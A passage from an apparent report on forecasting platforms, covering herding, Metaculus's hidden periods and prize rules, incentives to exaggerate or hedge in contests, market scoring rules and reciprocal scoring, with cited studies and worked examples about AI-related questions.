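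Teams were the most accurate, followed by people who could see the other forecasts, and then by those who could not. The table gives average Brier scores (0 to 2, lower is better) on questions that were open for at least a month. "Trained" forecasters had taken the project's short course on probability.

| | Untrained, first week | Untrained, last week | Trained, first week | Trained, last week |
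|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Seeing other forecasts helped trained people more than untrained ones, perhaps because the course taught them to average several estimates. Teamwork helped most near the end. Untrained team members beat untrained people working alone by 0.02 in the first week and 0.09 in the last, which means much of the benefit came too late for early warning.

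The project's teams also did badly on one surprise. A question that opened in September 2011 asked whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and then went lower. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15%. Untrained people working alone scored a slightly better 1.31, equivalent to about 19%. A single question proves little, and neither group gave much warning, but it shows that teammates can also talk one another into forecasts that are too low.

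### What separates the cases

Much of the apparent conflict arises because some results measure the accuracy of individuals and others measure the accuracy of the crowd forecast. Mellers and colleagues compared the scores of individuals, and seeing other forecasts also made individuals more accurate on Estimize. The experiment by Mellers and colleagues does not show whether seeing others' forecasts made the crowd forecast better or worse.

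In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from more than 2,000 of the project's participants. They found that teams and prediction markets consistently beat averages of individual forecasts.

The most likely explanation is that teams shared evidence as well as numbers. If a newcomer sees only that the crowd is at 20%, they can only move toward 20%. If a teammate posts the article behind a forecast of 50%, the newcomer can judge the article, combine it with what they know and perhaps go beyond 50%. Mellers and colleagues found that team members who commented more were more accurate, and that teams were still more accurate after allowing for when people forecast and how often they updated. But the teams had also received extra training in how to work together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sharing evidence from that of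 the training.

This suggests that a forecasting site could show the evidence in comments from the first day and hide the probabilities for longer. The probabilities would be only partly hidden, because a comment explaining why a forecast is high also reveals that it is high.

### Copying on Metaculus

Metaculus has reason to care whether forecasters can see its crowd forecast, because anyone who copies it can expect a positive Peer score. Metaculus explains that the crowd forecast usually beats the average forecaster because it is less noisy and less biased than most of the forecasts in it, and because it updates more often.

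The log score makes this advantage larger because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 80% and 20%. A forecaster who copies their average of 60% gets +17 Peer points if the answer is Yes and +23 if it is No, a gain either way. A forecaster who copies the median of 80%, which Metaculus would display, gets +46 if the answer is Yes and −46 if it is No. If events that the crowd puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, the expected score from copying the median is +28.

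Metaculus's main defense against copying is the hidden period, the opening days of many tournament questions when the crowd forecast isn't shown. Unlike Estimize's restriction, it ends at the same time for everyone, including people who have not forecast yet, so someone who wants to copy can wait until it ends.

Metaculus can penalize waiting by giving extra credit for the hidden period. Organizers can make that period count for 50% of a person's coverage of the question, or even all of it. If a question is open for 100 days and the first three are hidden, a 50% weight makes those three days count as much as the other 97. Someone who first forecasts on day 4 can then get at most 50% coverage, which would have halved their take under the old prize rule.

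The credit rewards people for having a forecast, whether or not they have thought about it. The accuracy part of the score discourages hasty guesses, but only weakly if people can replace them with the crowd forecast on day 4.

Spot scores deal with copying more directly because they normally count only the forecast each person has in place when the crowd forecast is revealed. Forecasters can't copy the crowd forecast before they see it, so a spot Peer score measures what they can work out for themselves or learn elsewhere.

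Metaculus has also considered accuracy measures that leave out any forecast at or close to the crowd forecast. These would remove copiers from the rankings, but also people who had reached the same number independently. A forecaster who agreed with the crowd might then enter a slightly different number so that the forecast counted.

### Is there herding on Metaculus?

One user looked for signs of herding in 626 yes/no questions that Metaculus had resolved within a year. The analysis covered only the first quarter of each question's life, to limit the effect of news. If later forecasters had mostly copied the crowd, the spread of forecasts should have narrowed as more people joined, but it barely changed. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 22 percentage points when four people had forecast and 21 points when 32 had.

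The crowd forecast also changed by an average of 9 points as the number of forecasters grew from four to eight, and by 7 points as the number grew from 16 to 32. The user concluded that there was little evidence of noticeable herding, or at least that herding did not increase as more people joined.

The data support only the second, weaker conclusion. If a fifth of forecasters copied the crowd from the beginning, the spread of forecasts would be too narrow at every stage but would not shrink. The user had no access to individual forecasts and no comparison group of people who couldn't see the crowd forecast. The analysis also stopped a quarter of the way through each question, before many people who forget about a question for months would have come back to it.

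A commenter who analyzed the forecasts differently found that people strongly prefer multiples of five, and that they still favor the median after allowing for that. This suggests some copying.

The evidence on accuracy is similarly mixed. In the 626 questions, the Brier score improved by about 0.012 each time the number of forecasters doubled, but the confidence interval included zero. Most of the improvement seemed to come from the first ten or so people. Later forecasters may add little because they copy, or because ten reasonable people are enough to answer most questions.

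Metaculus could run a better test on questions where it hides the crowd forecast at first. It could compare people who make their first forecast in the hours before the crowd forecast appears with people who make theirs in the hours after. News would be unlikely to explain any sudden bunching around the displayed number. The effect on accuracy would be harder to measure, because people who wait to see the crowd forecast may differ from those who don't.

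### Hiding the number from people who need it

Every method of protecting independent forecasts delays the warning for somebody. Hiding the crowd forecast for three days matters little on a question that is open for a year, but it takes up more than a fifth of a two-week question about whether a company will release a dangerous model. Questions on fast-moving subjects often need to be short, so the delay does the most harm on the subjects where readers most need an early warning.

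The hidden period also protects only the forecasts made at the start. An engineer who learns something important months later will see the crowd forecast when they log in to enter their own. Estimize's rule would help if this was the engineer's first forecast on the question, because the site would ask for a number before showing the crowd's. It would not help a forecaster who had entered 20% on day 1 and had been watching the crowd forecast ever since. A platform could hide the crowd forecast again after a major announcement, but that is when officials and journalists most want to see it.

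Giving decision-makers private access to the crowd forecast during the hidden period would avoid some of the delay, but it would exclude the public, and the number could leak to forecasters. Another option is to keep two crowd forecasts, one from the numbers people entered before seeing anyone else's and one from their latest revisions. Readers could then see whether a rise came from separate judgments or from people following one another, but they would still have to wait until enough people had forecast blind.

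## Leaderboards and prizes

Most platforms also rank their forecasters, and many pay prizes to those near the top. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but a first prize goes to whoever has the best total, regardless of the margin. A forecaster who wants to win may therefore accept a worse expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

The common worry that leaderboards make forecasters herd is reasonable for people already at the top, who could drop down the table if they were the only one who was wrong. Those below them have more reason to exaggerate, since they can't overtake anyone by entering the same forecasts.

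### The last question of a contest

Suppose Noor leads Theo by 0.05 in total Brier score (0 to 1 per question, lower is better) with one yes/no question left. Both believe the probability of Yes is 70%, and only first place wins a prize.

If both enter 70%, they get the same penalty and Noor wins. But if Theo enters 85% and the answer is Yes, Noor's penalty is 0.09 and Theo's is 0.0225, which is enough for Theo to take the lead. Any entry above 80% would also be enough. Entering 85% instead of 70% raises Theo's chance of winning from zero to 70% and increases Theo's expected penalty by 0.0225.

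| Noor enters | Theo enters | Theo's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 70% | 85% | 70% |
| 85% | 85% | 0% |
| 78% | 100% | 0% |
| 78% | 40% | 30% |

If Noor can see Theo's forecast, copying it guarantees the win (third row). If not, Noor can enter 78%, which is just high enough that Theo can't catch up on a Yes even with a forecast of 100%. Theo can then win only by betting on No.

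In the third row, Theo is exaggerating and Noor is herding. Their average forecast is 85%, although both believe the probability is 70% and neither has learned anything new.

On an unlikely event, exaggeration can hide a risk or raise a false alarm, depending on the size of the lead. Suppose Noor and Theo both think an event has a 10% chance, and Noor enters 10%. If Noor's lead is 0.005, Theo can win 90% of the time by entering 5%. If the lead is 0.05, Theo can't win on a No, and does best by entering 15% and hoping for a Yes.

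### What the theory predicts

The standard result in economics comes from a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, in which two forecasters predict one event. Each cares partly about their own score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the finding that people who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

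They give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. By entering anything above 90%, the first forecaster would instead win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

Exaggeration can make the crowd forecast more accurate. In a 2013 model by Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Phillip Pfeifer, forecasters have some public and some private information, and the simple average of their competitive forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. In the benchmark example from the discussion of herding, the best estimate was almost 64%, but honest forecasts averaged only 52% because each one counted the same public information. If competition pushed everyone to 58%, the average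 would be closer to the best estimate.

The benefit depends on how the platform combines forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues note that the best methods already correct for overlapping information, for example by pushing the average away from 50%, and can use honest forecasts. Exaggeration also improves the average only if everyone exaggerates in proportion to their evidence. Theo's 85% reflected the gap on the leaderboard, which is not evidence about the event.

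### Long contests and live leaderboards

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty does not always win a forecasting contest, even one with many questions. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and enter 50% each time.

Suppose there are 100 questions, on each of which the likelier answer has a 60% chance. The uninformed forecasters score 0.25 on every question. An informed forecaster who honestly enters 60% beats them only if the likelier answer turns out right more than 55% of the time, and the chance of that is 82%. Entering 55% instead worsens the expected score, but it lowers the threshold to 52.5% and raises the chance of winning to 94%. Monroe and colleagues call this way of protecting a lead hedging.

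Their theorem covers contests of any length above a minimum. For example, if each question's likelier answer has a 90% chance and there are at least 32 questions, entering 70% throughout is strictly better than any nearly honest strategy. The theorem does not give the size of the advantage, which can be very small. With 32 questions, the honest forecaster wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The incentive to hedge matters most to a forecaster with a modest edge.

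Monroe and colleagues also show that two rivals will be nearly honest when each is unsure what the other will enter and has a realistic chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. In that range, each extra point of score adds about the same amount to a forecaster's chance of winning, so maximizing the expected score also maximizes that chance. But extra points add little to the chance of a forecaster who is far ahead, while one who is far behind needs an unusually good result and will accept a lower expected score for more variance.

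Adding questions reduces the distortion slowly. The researchers' upper limit on it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving that limit takes 16 times as many questions. In a long enough contest, differences in skill also leave the weaker forecaster with no realistic chance, and the guarantee fails. With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled forecasters to exaggerate.

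A live leaderboard makes this worse by letting people see when they are far ahead or far behind. Monroe and colleagues suggest revealing less. A platform could publish ranks only after a tournament ends, or show people only their own scores. MacKay (2025) argues in *Who has the best probabilities* that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance. That would suit a football tournament, but a warning system needs people to update their forecasts.

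### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone forecasts honestly, first place is weak evidence of skill. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 300 people and 100 yes/no questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The most accurate person knew every true probability, and the least accurate was typically off by 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th best forecaster, and the best never won.

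The best forecasters make almost the same predictions, so they get almost the same scores. Less accurate forecasters' predictions vary more, and in a large field a few will have erred in the direction of what happened. Suppose every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who randomly enters 40% or 60% expects a worse score of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating 25, so in a field of hundreds someone probably will.

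The result is much less extreme if nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous gave even the best forecaster a typical error of 15 points, that forecaster won more often than anyone else, though still less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, but in real contests most people misread the same evidence in the same way.

Comparisons between two forecasters are more reliable. In the simulations, a forecaster whose typical error was 5 points smaller than the other's won about 75% of the time over 100 questions, and one with a 10-point advantage won about 90% of the time. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's probabilities typically differ by 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won a World Cup contest by 0.002 over 64 matches.

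Anyone recruiting forecasters for a warning panel should choose a group with good scores over hundreds of questions, not the winners of a few tournaments. Aldous quotes evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years after the Good Judgment Project selected them, but thinks the assumption that a good tournament result shows skill deserves more scrutiny.

### Contests that reward honesty

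Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true beliefs if it picks the winner without randomness. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but forecasters can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast cannot affect who wins.

Their solution is a lottery. On a question with *n* forecasters, it gives each of them

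Chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores)

The score here is 1 minus the squared error, so it lies between 0 and 1. The forecasters' chances of winning are never negative and add up to 1. Because a forecaster's chance rises linearly with their score, the same forecast maximizes both.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster's chance of winning is 50.5% if they report honestly and 49.4% if they enter 95%. Under a winner-take-all rule, those chances were 20% and about 80%. But the lottery is almost a coin toss, so it rewards skill only weakly. Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

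This version guarantees honesty only if learning about one event does not change people's beliefs about the others. AI questions often don't meet this condition, since a record on one benchmark can change forecasts about many others. The basic model also assumes that everyone submits all their forecasts before the first question resolves.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that lotteries also need many questions to find the best forecaster in a large field. The number needed grows slightly faster than the number of contestants, whereas ordinary ranking needs only a few more questions each time the field doubles, provided contestants are honest. Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used a lottery, and suggest that organizers dislike choosing winners at random.

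Their alternative, WOMAC, does not involve chance. For each forecaster and question, it uses the results of all the other questions to find the best way to combine the other people's forecasts. It then scores the forecaster by their distance from that combined forecast instead of from the outcome. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. Someone who said 6% gets a very poor score under ordinary rules, but a good one under WOMAC if the combined forecast was 4%. On real forecasting data, WOMAC predicted people's later performance better than the standard method.

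WOMAC would suit a panel that wanted to identify consistently good forecasters, but not one that wanted to reward unexpected warnings. If one engineer gives an AI development a 60% chance and everyone else gives it 4%, the engineer gets a poor score even if it happens, because WOMAC compares each forecast with a combined forecast that the question's own outcome does not affect. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that WOMAC's complexity makes its incentives hard to analyze.

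### What competing forecasters do

Professional forecasters seem to exaggerate. Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, applied the sign test described earlier to 11,842 forecasts of the purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of US manufacturers. Bloomberg published the forecasts, which came from 224 firms between 1998 and 2014. The forecasts showed exaggeration in 15 of the 16 years. Of the 158 firms with at least ten forecasts, about 40% exaggerated, and the others showed no bias.

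Broughton and Lobo think that forecasters want recognition for being the most accurate in a given month. An award-winning analyst told them that people send Bloomberg forecasts for "Pride, publicity, and career advancement via name recognition". Firms that exaggerated more also had larger errors. However, Clements showed that careless mistakes can look like exaggeration in the sign test. Such mistakes also make errors larger, so some of the firms may simply have been careless.

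In *Experimental Evidence on Forecaster (anti-) Herding in Sports Markets*, Bühren, Meyer and Pierdzioch (2020) had people predict German football results and paid either the single most accurate forecaster or several of the most accurate equally. People exaggerated overall, and more exaggeration went with less accuracy. But winner-takes-all pay reduced exaggeration and improved the forecasts, possibly because the bigger prize made people try harder. This suggests that the theory may overstate how strategically ordinary forecasters behave.

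MacKay saw both predicted strategies in contests at the University of York's mathematics department. In the first contest, in 2010, MacKay was leading with a few matches left and switched to more cautious probabilities, which turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been using the bookmakers' odds all along, so the two forecasts converged and MacKay won. In later contests, which used the log score, some players gambled everything near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

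Some contestants plan for the prize from the beginning. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict US college basketball results. He modeled both the games and what rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues note that this takes effort away from predicting the games.

Seeing rivals' strategies and results may also discourage research. In an experiment reported in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (2024), people gathered less evidence under competitive pay when they could see both their peers' strategies and how well those peers had done. This did not happen when they saw only one of the two, or when they saw both under noncompetitive pay. A site with a public leaderboard and visible individual forecasts provides both kinds of feedback.

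These studies do not show how often people distort their forecasts on platforms with AI questions. A platform could check by comparing forecasters just above and just below the prize cutoff in the last weeks of a tournament. If prizes distort forecasts, those just below the cutoff should move further from the crowd's forecast than those just above it.

### Metaculus's rankings and prizes

Since a redesign in November 2023, Metaculus's leaderboards have included one for average Peer score, which favors careful work on a few questions, and one for total Baseline score, which favors forecasting on many. The top 1% of a leaderboard earn gold medals, so forecasters just inside that group get a much better reward than those just outside it.

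According to *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*, Metaculus ranks people in a tournament by the sum of their Peer scores and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. People with a negative sum get nothing. Metaculus adopted this rule in March 2024, partly because a single user had won over 90% of the money in some earlier tournaments, which discouraged people who fell behind.

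Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring Trade Offs Decisions* explains the choice between squaring the sum and taking its exponential. Both would give top forecasters a larger share, but with enough questions the exponential would give everything to one person. The table shows how three people would divide a prize pool. The exponential column uses the sum divided by 100.

| Sum of Peer scores | Proportional prizes | Squared | Exponential |
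|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 76% | 63% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% | 23% |
| 50 | 14% | 5% | 14% |

If the tournament had ten times as many questions and everyone's total score were ten times as large, each forecaster's share of the prize would stay the same under the squared rule, but the exponential rule would give the leader 99.995% of the prize.

Squaring increases the penalty for entering late. A forecaster who enters every question halfway through, and does equally well each day, gets half the sum and about a quarter of the prize. The reward for avoiding a small delay is still tiny, since a forecaster whose delay lowers their score by 0.4% loses about 0.8% of their prize.

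The prize formula also rewards risk. Suppose that everyone, including you, believes the last question of a tournament has a 60% chance of resolving Yes, and everyone else enters 60%. If you enter 80% instead, you gain 29 Peer points if the answer is Yes and lose 69 if it is No, an expected loss of about 10 points. The table shows how this affects the squared sum, which determines the prize.

| Sum before the last question | Squared sum if you enter 60% | Expected squared sum if you enter 80% |
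|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 497 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,723 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,325 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 38,232 |

Someone with few points has little to lose, because a negative sum pays the same as zero. With 200 points, the gamble is a bad idea. If the total of everyone else's squared sums stays roughly the same, the best forecast for someone sure to finish with a positive sum satisfies

best odds = honest odds × (final sum if Yes) / (final sum if No)

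where the odds are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Suppose everyone else enters 60% and you believe 80%. With 400 points you should enter about 85%, and with 2,000 points about 81%. Squaring therefore never rewards a leader for hedging, unlike a single first prize, and its incentive to exaggerate fades as people collect points. A person who also wants a medal still has a reason to protect their rank.

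These calculations suggest that long tournaments with many questions are safest. The Metaculus Cup, which runs for four months and has a $5,000 prize pool, adds about four questions a week. In simulations from *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, a perfect forecaster in a five-question contest with 30 rivals finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts. After about ten questions, the benefit from distorting any single forecast was much smaller.

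But ten questions are not enough to remove the incentive altogether. In another of the paper's simulations, with ten yes/no questions, skilled forecasters who changed the forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% did best. Both they and unskilled forecasters with lucky errors reached the top five more often than honest forecasters who were as skilled as the first group.

### Avoiding questions and withholding information

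Leaderboards also affect which questions people answer. Ranking by average score discourages forecasters from entering hard questions, while ranking by total score encourages them to enter every question, even when they have nothing to add. In 2021, Metaculus ranked people by total points. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports one author's estimate that a newcomer could then reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd forecast. At least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd.

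Summed Peer scores reduce both problems, since a hard question can add to a person's total and answering many questions earns fewer points by itself. But someone leading near the end of a tournament can still protect their rank by skipping a new question where they disagree with everyone. If that disagreement reflects early evidence of an AI development, the crowd doesn't get the warning.

Withholding information may do more harm, because the people who do it have already found something worth reporting. The discoverer in the earlier example could expect about 16 Peer points if nobody else updated, and almost none if everyone copied them the next day. If they had 400 points from other questions, keeping quiet would increase the square of their total by about 8%.

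On Metaculus, such a forecaster can update their own forecast without revealing much, because other users see only the crowd forecast. They have an incentive to enter the number without explaining it, since one person's entry may barely move the median, while a comment with the evidence could lead dozens of people to update.

There is some evidence that competition discourages forecasters from sharing information. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast on, with a median of 9%. One of the ten said they now commented less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better for them not to share. The paper does not compare these forecasters with people who were not competing, and many forecasters may just dislike writing comments.

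Participation was low in the first round of Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize pool, so the organizers required at least three comments per person in later rounds. Such a rule gets people to write something, but they can still withhold their best evidence.

Competitors could also publish false information. The paper describes a 2017 poll, apparently fake, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in the incumbent's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. The pollsters may have wanted attention more than money, and the paper does not consider misleading information an urgent problem on forecasting sites. But a fake benchmark result could have a similar effect on an AI question, particularly one with few forecasters.

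Metaculus has responded partly by rewarding comments. Its comment medals use an h-index, borrowed from academic publishing. A score of 10 means that ten of someone's comments have at least ten upvotes each. This gives people a reason to explain themselves, but upvotes tend to come from readers who find a comment useful now, and Metaculus awards its cash prizes for accuracy. Metaculus says the Peer score came from a suggestion by Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the paper. The score fixed some problems with the old points, but it still rewards secrecy because it measures performance against other forecasters.

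The paper itself proposes paying forecasters partly for the crowd's accuracy. Each person's reward would combine their own Brier score with the crowd forecast's, measured against a starting forecast set by the organizers. Forecasters would then earn more by sharing evidence. The organizers would have to pay each reward directly, because dividing a fixed prize pool in proportion to the rewards would make forecasters compete with each other again. The organizers could not know the total cost in advance, which makes the idea unattractive to funders.

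A simpler option is to pay a group according to the accuracy of its joint forecast. Members would then gain by sharing what they know with one another, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did. Competing groups would still have reason to withhold information from each other, so a warning system would do better to put its best-informed forecasters in the same group.

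## Paying forecasters for moving the crowd, and scoring questions that resolve years away

Under a time-averaged score, a forecaster who discovers something earns barely more than a copier who follows a day later. The economist Robin Hanson designed a rule that pays the discoverer and not the copier. Under a market scoring rule, each question has one shared forecast, which anyone can replace at any time. When the question resolves, each person gets the score of the forecast they entered minus the score of the forecast they replaced. With the log score, this is

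Payment = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, and b sets the size of the stakes. In the examples below, b is 1 unless otherwise stated.

Suppose the shared forecast is 20% and someone with new evidence moves it to 50%. They earn ln(2.5), or 0.92, if the event happens and lose ln(1.6), or 0.47, if it doesn't. If they believe the probability is 50%, they can therefore expect to gain 0.22. A follower who agrees with 50% leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing.

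*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that this expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new forecast and the old one. Unlike a time-averaged score, a market scoring rule pays the full gain to whoever makes the change, however little time the question has left.

The next table follows one question through three changes.

| Person | Change | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
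|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% to 50% | +0.92 | −0.47 |
| Jonas | 50% to 40% | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| Priya | 40% to 70% | +0.56 | −0.69 |
| Total | 20% to 70% | +1.25 | −0.98 |

The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the organizer pays only for the overall improvement. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the organizer can lose at most b × ln 2, or $693 if b is $1,000, however many people take part.

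Most platforms that use the rule present it as share trading. A program sells Yes and No shares and raises the price of whichever kind people buy. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that a trader who considers only the current round will buy until the price equals their belief. Because the program always trades, even a lone informed person can profit. In an ordinary market, that person needs someone to trade with, and Chen and colleagues note that a rational trader might refuse, since the offer itself suggests that the person making it knows something.

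### Speed and capital

The rule rewards whoever updates the forecast first, even if they have discovered nothing. When a company announces a benchmark record, everyone can see that a forecast of 20% is out of date. The first person to correct it earns the expected 0.22, and a specialist who arrives an hour later earns nothing. This keeps the shared forecast current, which is good for a warning system, but it rewards alertness more than research.

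The opening forecast can create an even bigger windfall. If organizers open a far-fetched question at 50%, the first person to move it to an honest 2% can expect to gain 0.60. Starting from a reasonable estimate avoids this. The rule still gives little reward for reporting small risks, since raising a forecast from 1% to 5% has an expected gain of only 0.04.

Traders also have to put up money. To move the price from 20% to 50%, they pay 0.47 for shares that will be worth 1.39 if the event happens, and they can't use that money until the question resolves or they sell. On a distant question, this can keep well-informed people out of the market. Suppose a trader believes 50% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The most they would pay for a share that might return $1 in 20 years is

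$0.50 / 1.04²⁰ = $0.23

The same is true of a No share, so at any price between 23% and 77%, this trader has no reason to buy either share. On a one-year question, the range would be only 48% to 52%. Paying interest on the money that traders put up would remove most of this problem.

Even on questions that resolve soon, a trader may run out of money before the price matches their belief. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proposes that traders deposit their budget and state their belief. The market then moves the forecast part of the way toward that belief, and later traders can work out what earlier traders believed.

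### Waiting and bluffing

A trader who can trade only once does best by being honest. One who can choose when to trade, or trade again later, may do better by waiting or by misleading others first. Chen and colleagues find that whether these strategies help depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related.

Suppose a finished AI model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous capability, and two engineers test it separately. Each test is right 70% of the time. The engineers' evidence overlaps because both tests measure the same thing.

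Suppose a company will release a model only if it passes a safety test and the board approves. The two conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being met, so the forecast of a release starts at 25%. One person knows the test result and another knows the board's decision. Each piece of information is worth more when combined with the other.

| Information | Average gain from trading first | Average gain from trading second |
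|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same model | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| Two conditions for a release | 0.216 | 0.347 |

In the release example, whoever trades second knows both facts and can move the price to 0% or 100%, while whoever trades first can move it only to 0% or 50%. Both traders therefore want to wait, and the price stays at 25% even though together they know the answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that when evidence overlaps, as in the first example, the only equilibrium is for traders to reveal what they know honestly and immediately. This no longer holds when traders have independent pieces of information that jointly affect the outcome. They may even bluff, betting against their own information to profit from correcting other people's mistakes. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, work out the equilibria for this case and conclude that traders race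 to delay. A trader whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished.

AI questions probably include both kinds. Questions about what an existing model can do resemble the first example, while questions about the date of a release or a new law resemble the second, because those dates depend on decisions by several people who each know their own plans.

One remedy is to shrink the payments over time. Chen and colleagues multiply them by a discount factor after each round of trading, and prove that in a two-person market the price then converges on the forecast justified by both traders' combined information. In the release example, waiting one round is not worthwhile if the factor is below 0.62. A discount that steep would also cut the reward for someone who learned something new later, which is a serious drawback on a question that stays open for years.

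*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) presents markets in which honesty is the best strategy, without the restrictive conditions that the standard version needs. The organizer risks a larger loss, and the paper shows that no design could achieve this with a smaller one.

Real traders seem less strategic than the theory assumes. *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) tested market scoring rules in the laboratory. When people traded in a fixed order, those with complementary information delayed more, as predicted, but didn't bluff more. When anyone could trade at any time, as on most real platforms, the predicted differences did not appear.

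### Markets compared with polls

The Good Judgment Project ran both kinds of market alongside polls in which people entered probabilities. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In the project's third season, organizers randomly assigned 1,343 people to one of two play-money markets with the same 147 questions. People in one market traded only with each other, while those in the other traded with a program that used the log version of Hanson's rule.

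The market with the program had a Brier score of 0.211 (on a scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better), compared with 0.245 for the other. Its advantage was largest on questions with few traders and early in a question's life, and had almost disappeared by the time questions resolved. This matters for early warning because a new question about an obscure AI development will usually have few traders. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people avoid putting money into distant questions, which leaves fewer offers on the market and discourages others from trading.

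In the fourth season, the project compared the program-run markets with polls whose members worked in teams. The table gives Brier scores on 136 questions.

| | Markets | Team polls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. Choosing better forecasters mattered much more, even though the superforecaster groups were less than a third the size of the others. The superforecasters weren't randomly assigned, and many chose which system to join, so their row is weaker evidence about the systems.

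The polls used an algorithm that gave more weight to accurate people and pushed the average away from 50%. When the researchers pushed the superforecasters' market prices away from 50% in the same way, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The prices had therefore been too cautious, and a shortage of money may be one reason. Each trader started with $10,000, a winning share paid $100, and the liquidity parameter b was 250. Moving a price from 20% to 50% would have cost $11,750, so a trader who spent the full $10,000 would have reached only 46%. Atanasov and colleagues point out that a smaller b would let each order move the price further.

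Market earnings were also a less reliable guide to ordinary forecasters' skill than poll scores were. The correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.20 in the markets and 0.38 in the polls, probably because one large bet can decide a trader's total earnings. But the top 2% from each system did equally well when they later worked together.

These questions were open for a median of 82 days, so the results provide little evidence about markets on questions that last for years, where tying up money costs much more.

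### Scoring people against other people

Some important AI questions won't resolve for decades, and some never will, such as how much a safety law reduced the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Betting is especially unsuited to questions about human extinction. Nobody could collect winnings from a Yes bet, so traders could profit only by pushing the price down.

An alternative is to score each forecast against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person more the closer they come to predicting the other group's median. If the other group is careful and trying to be right, a forecaster's best prediction of its median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

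The method's weakness is that people can agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious research. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that one member always does the research, and expects research to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. The method therefore needs forecasters with a reputation for effort.

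To test this, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one group $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes and another group the same prizes for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group was entered in a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

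| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against other people | −0.52 | −0.51 |
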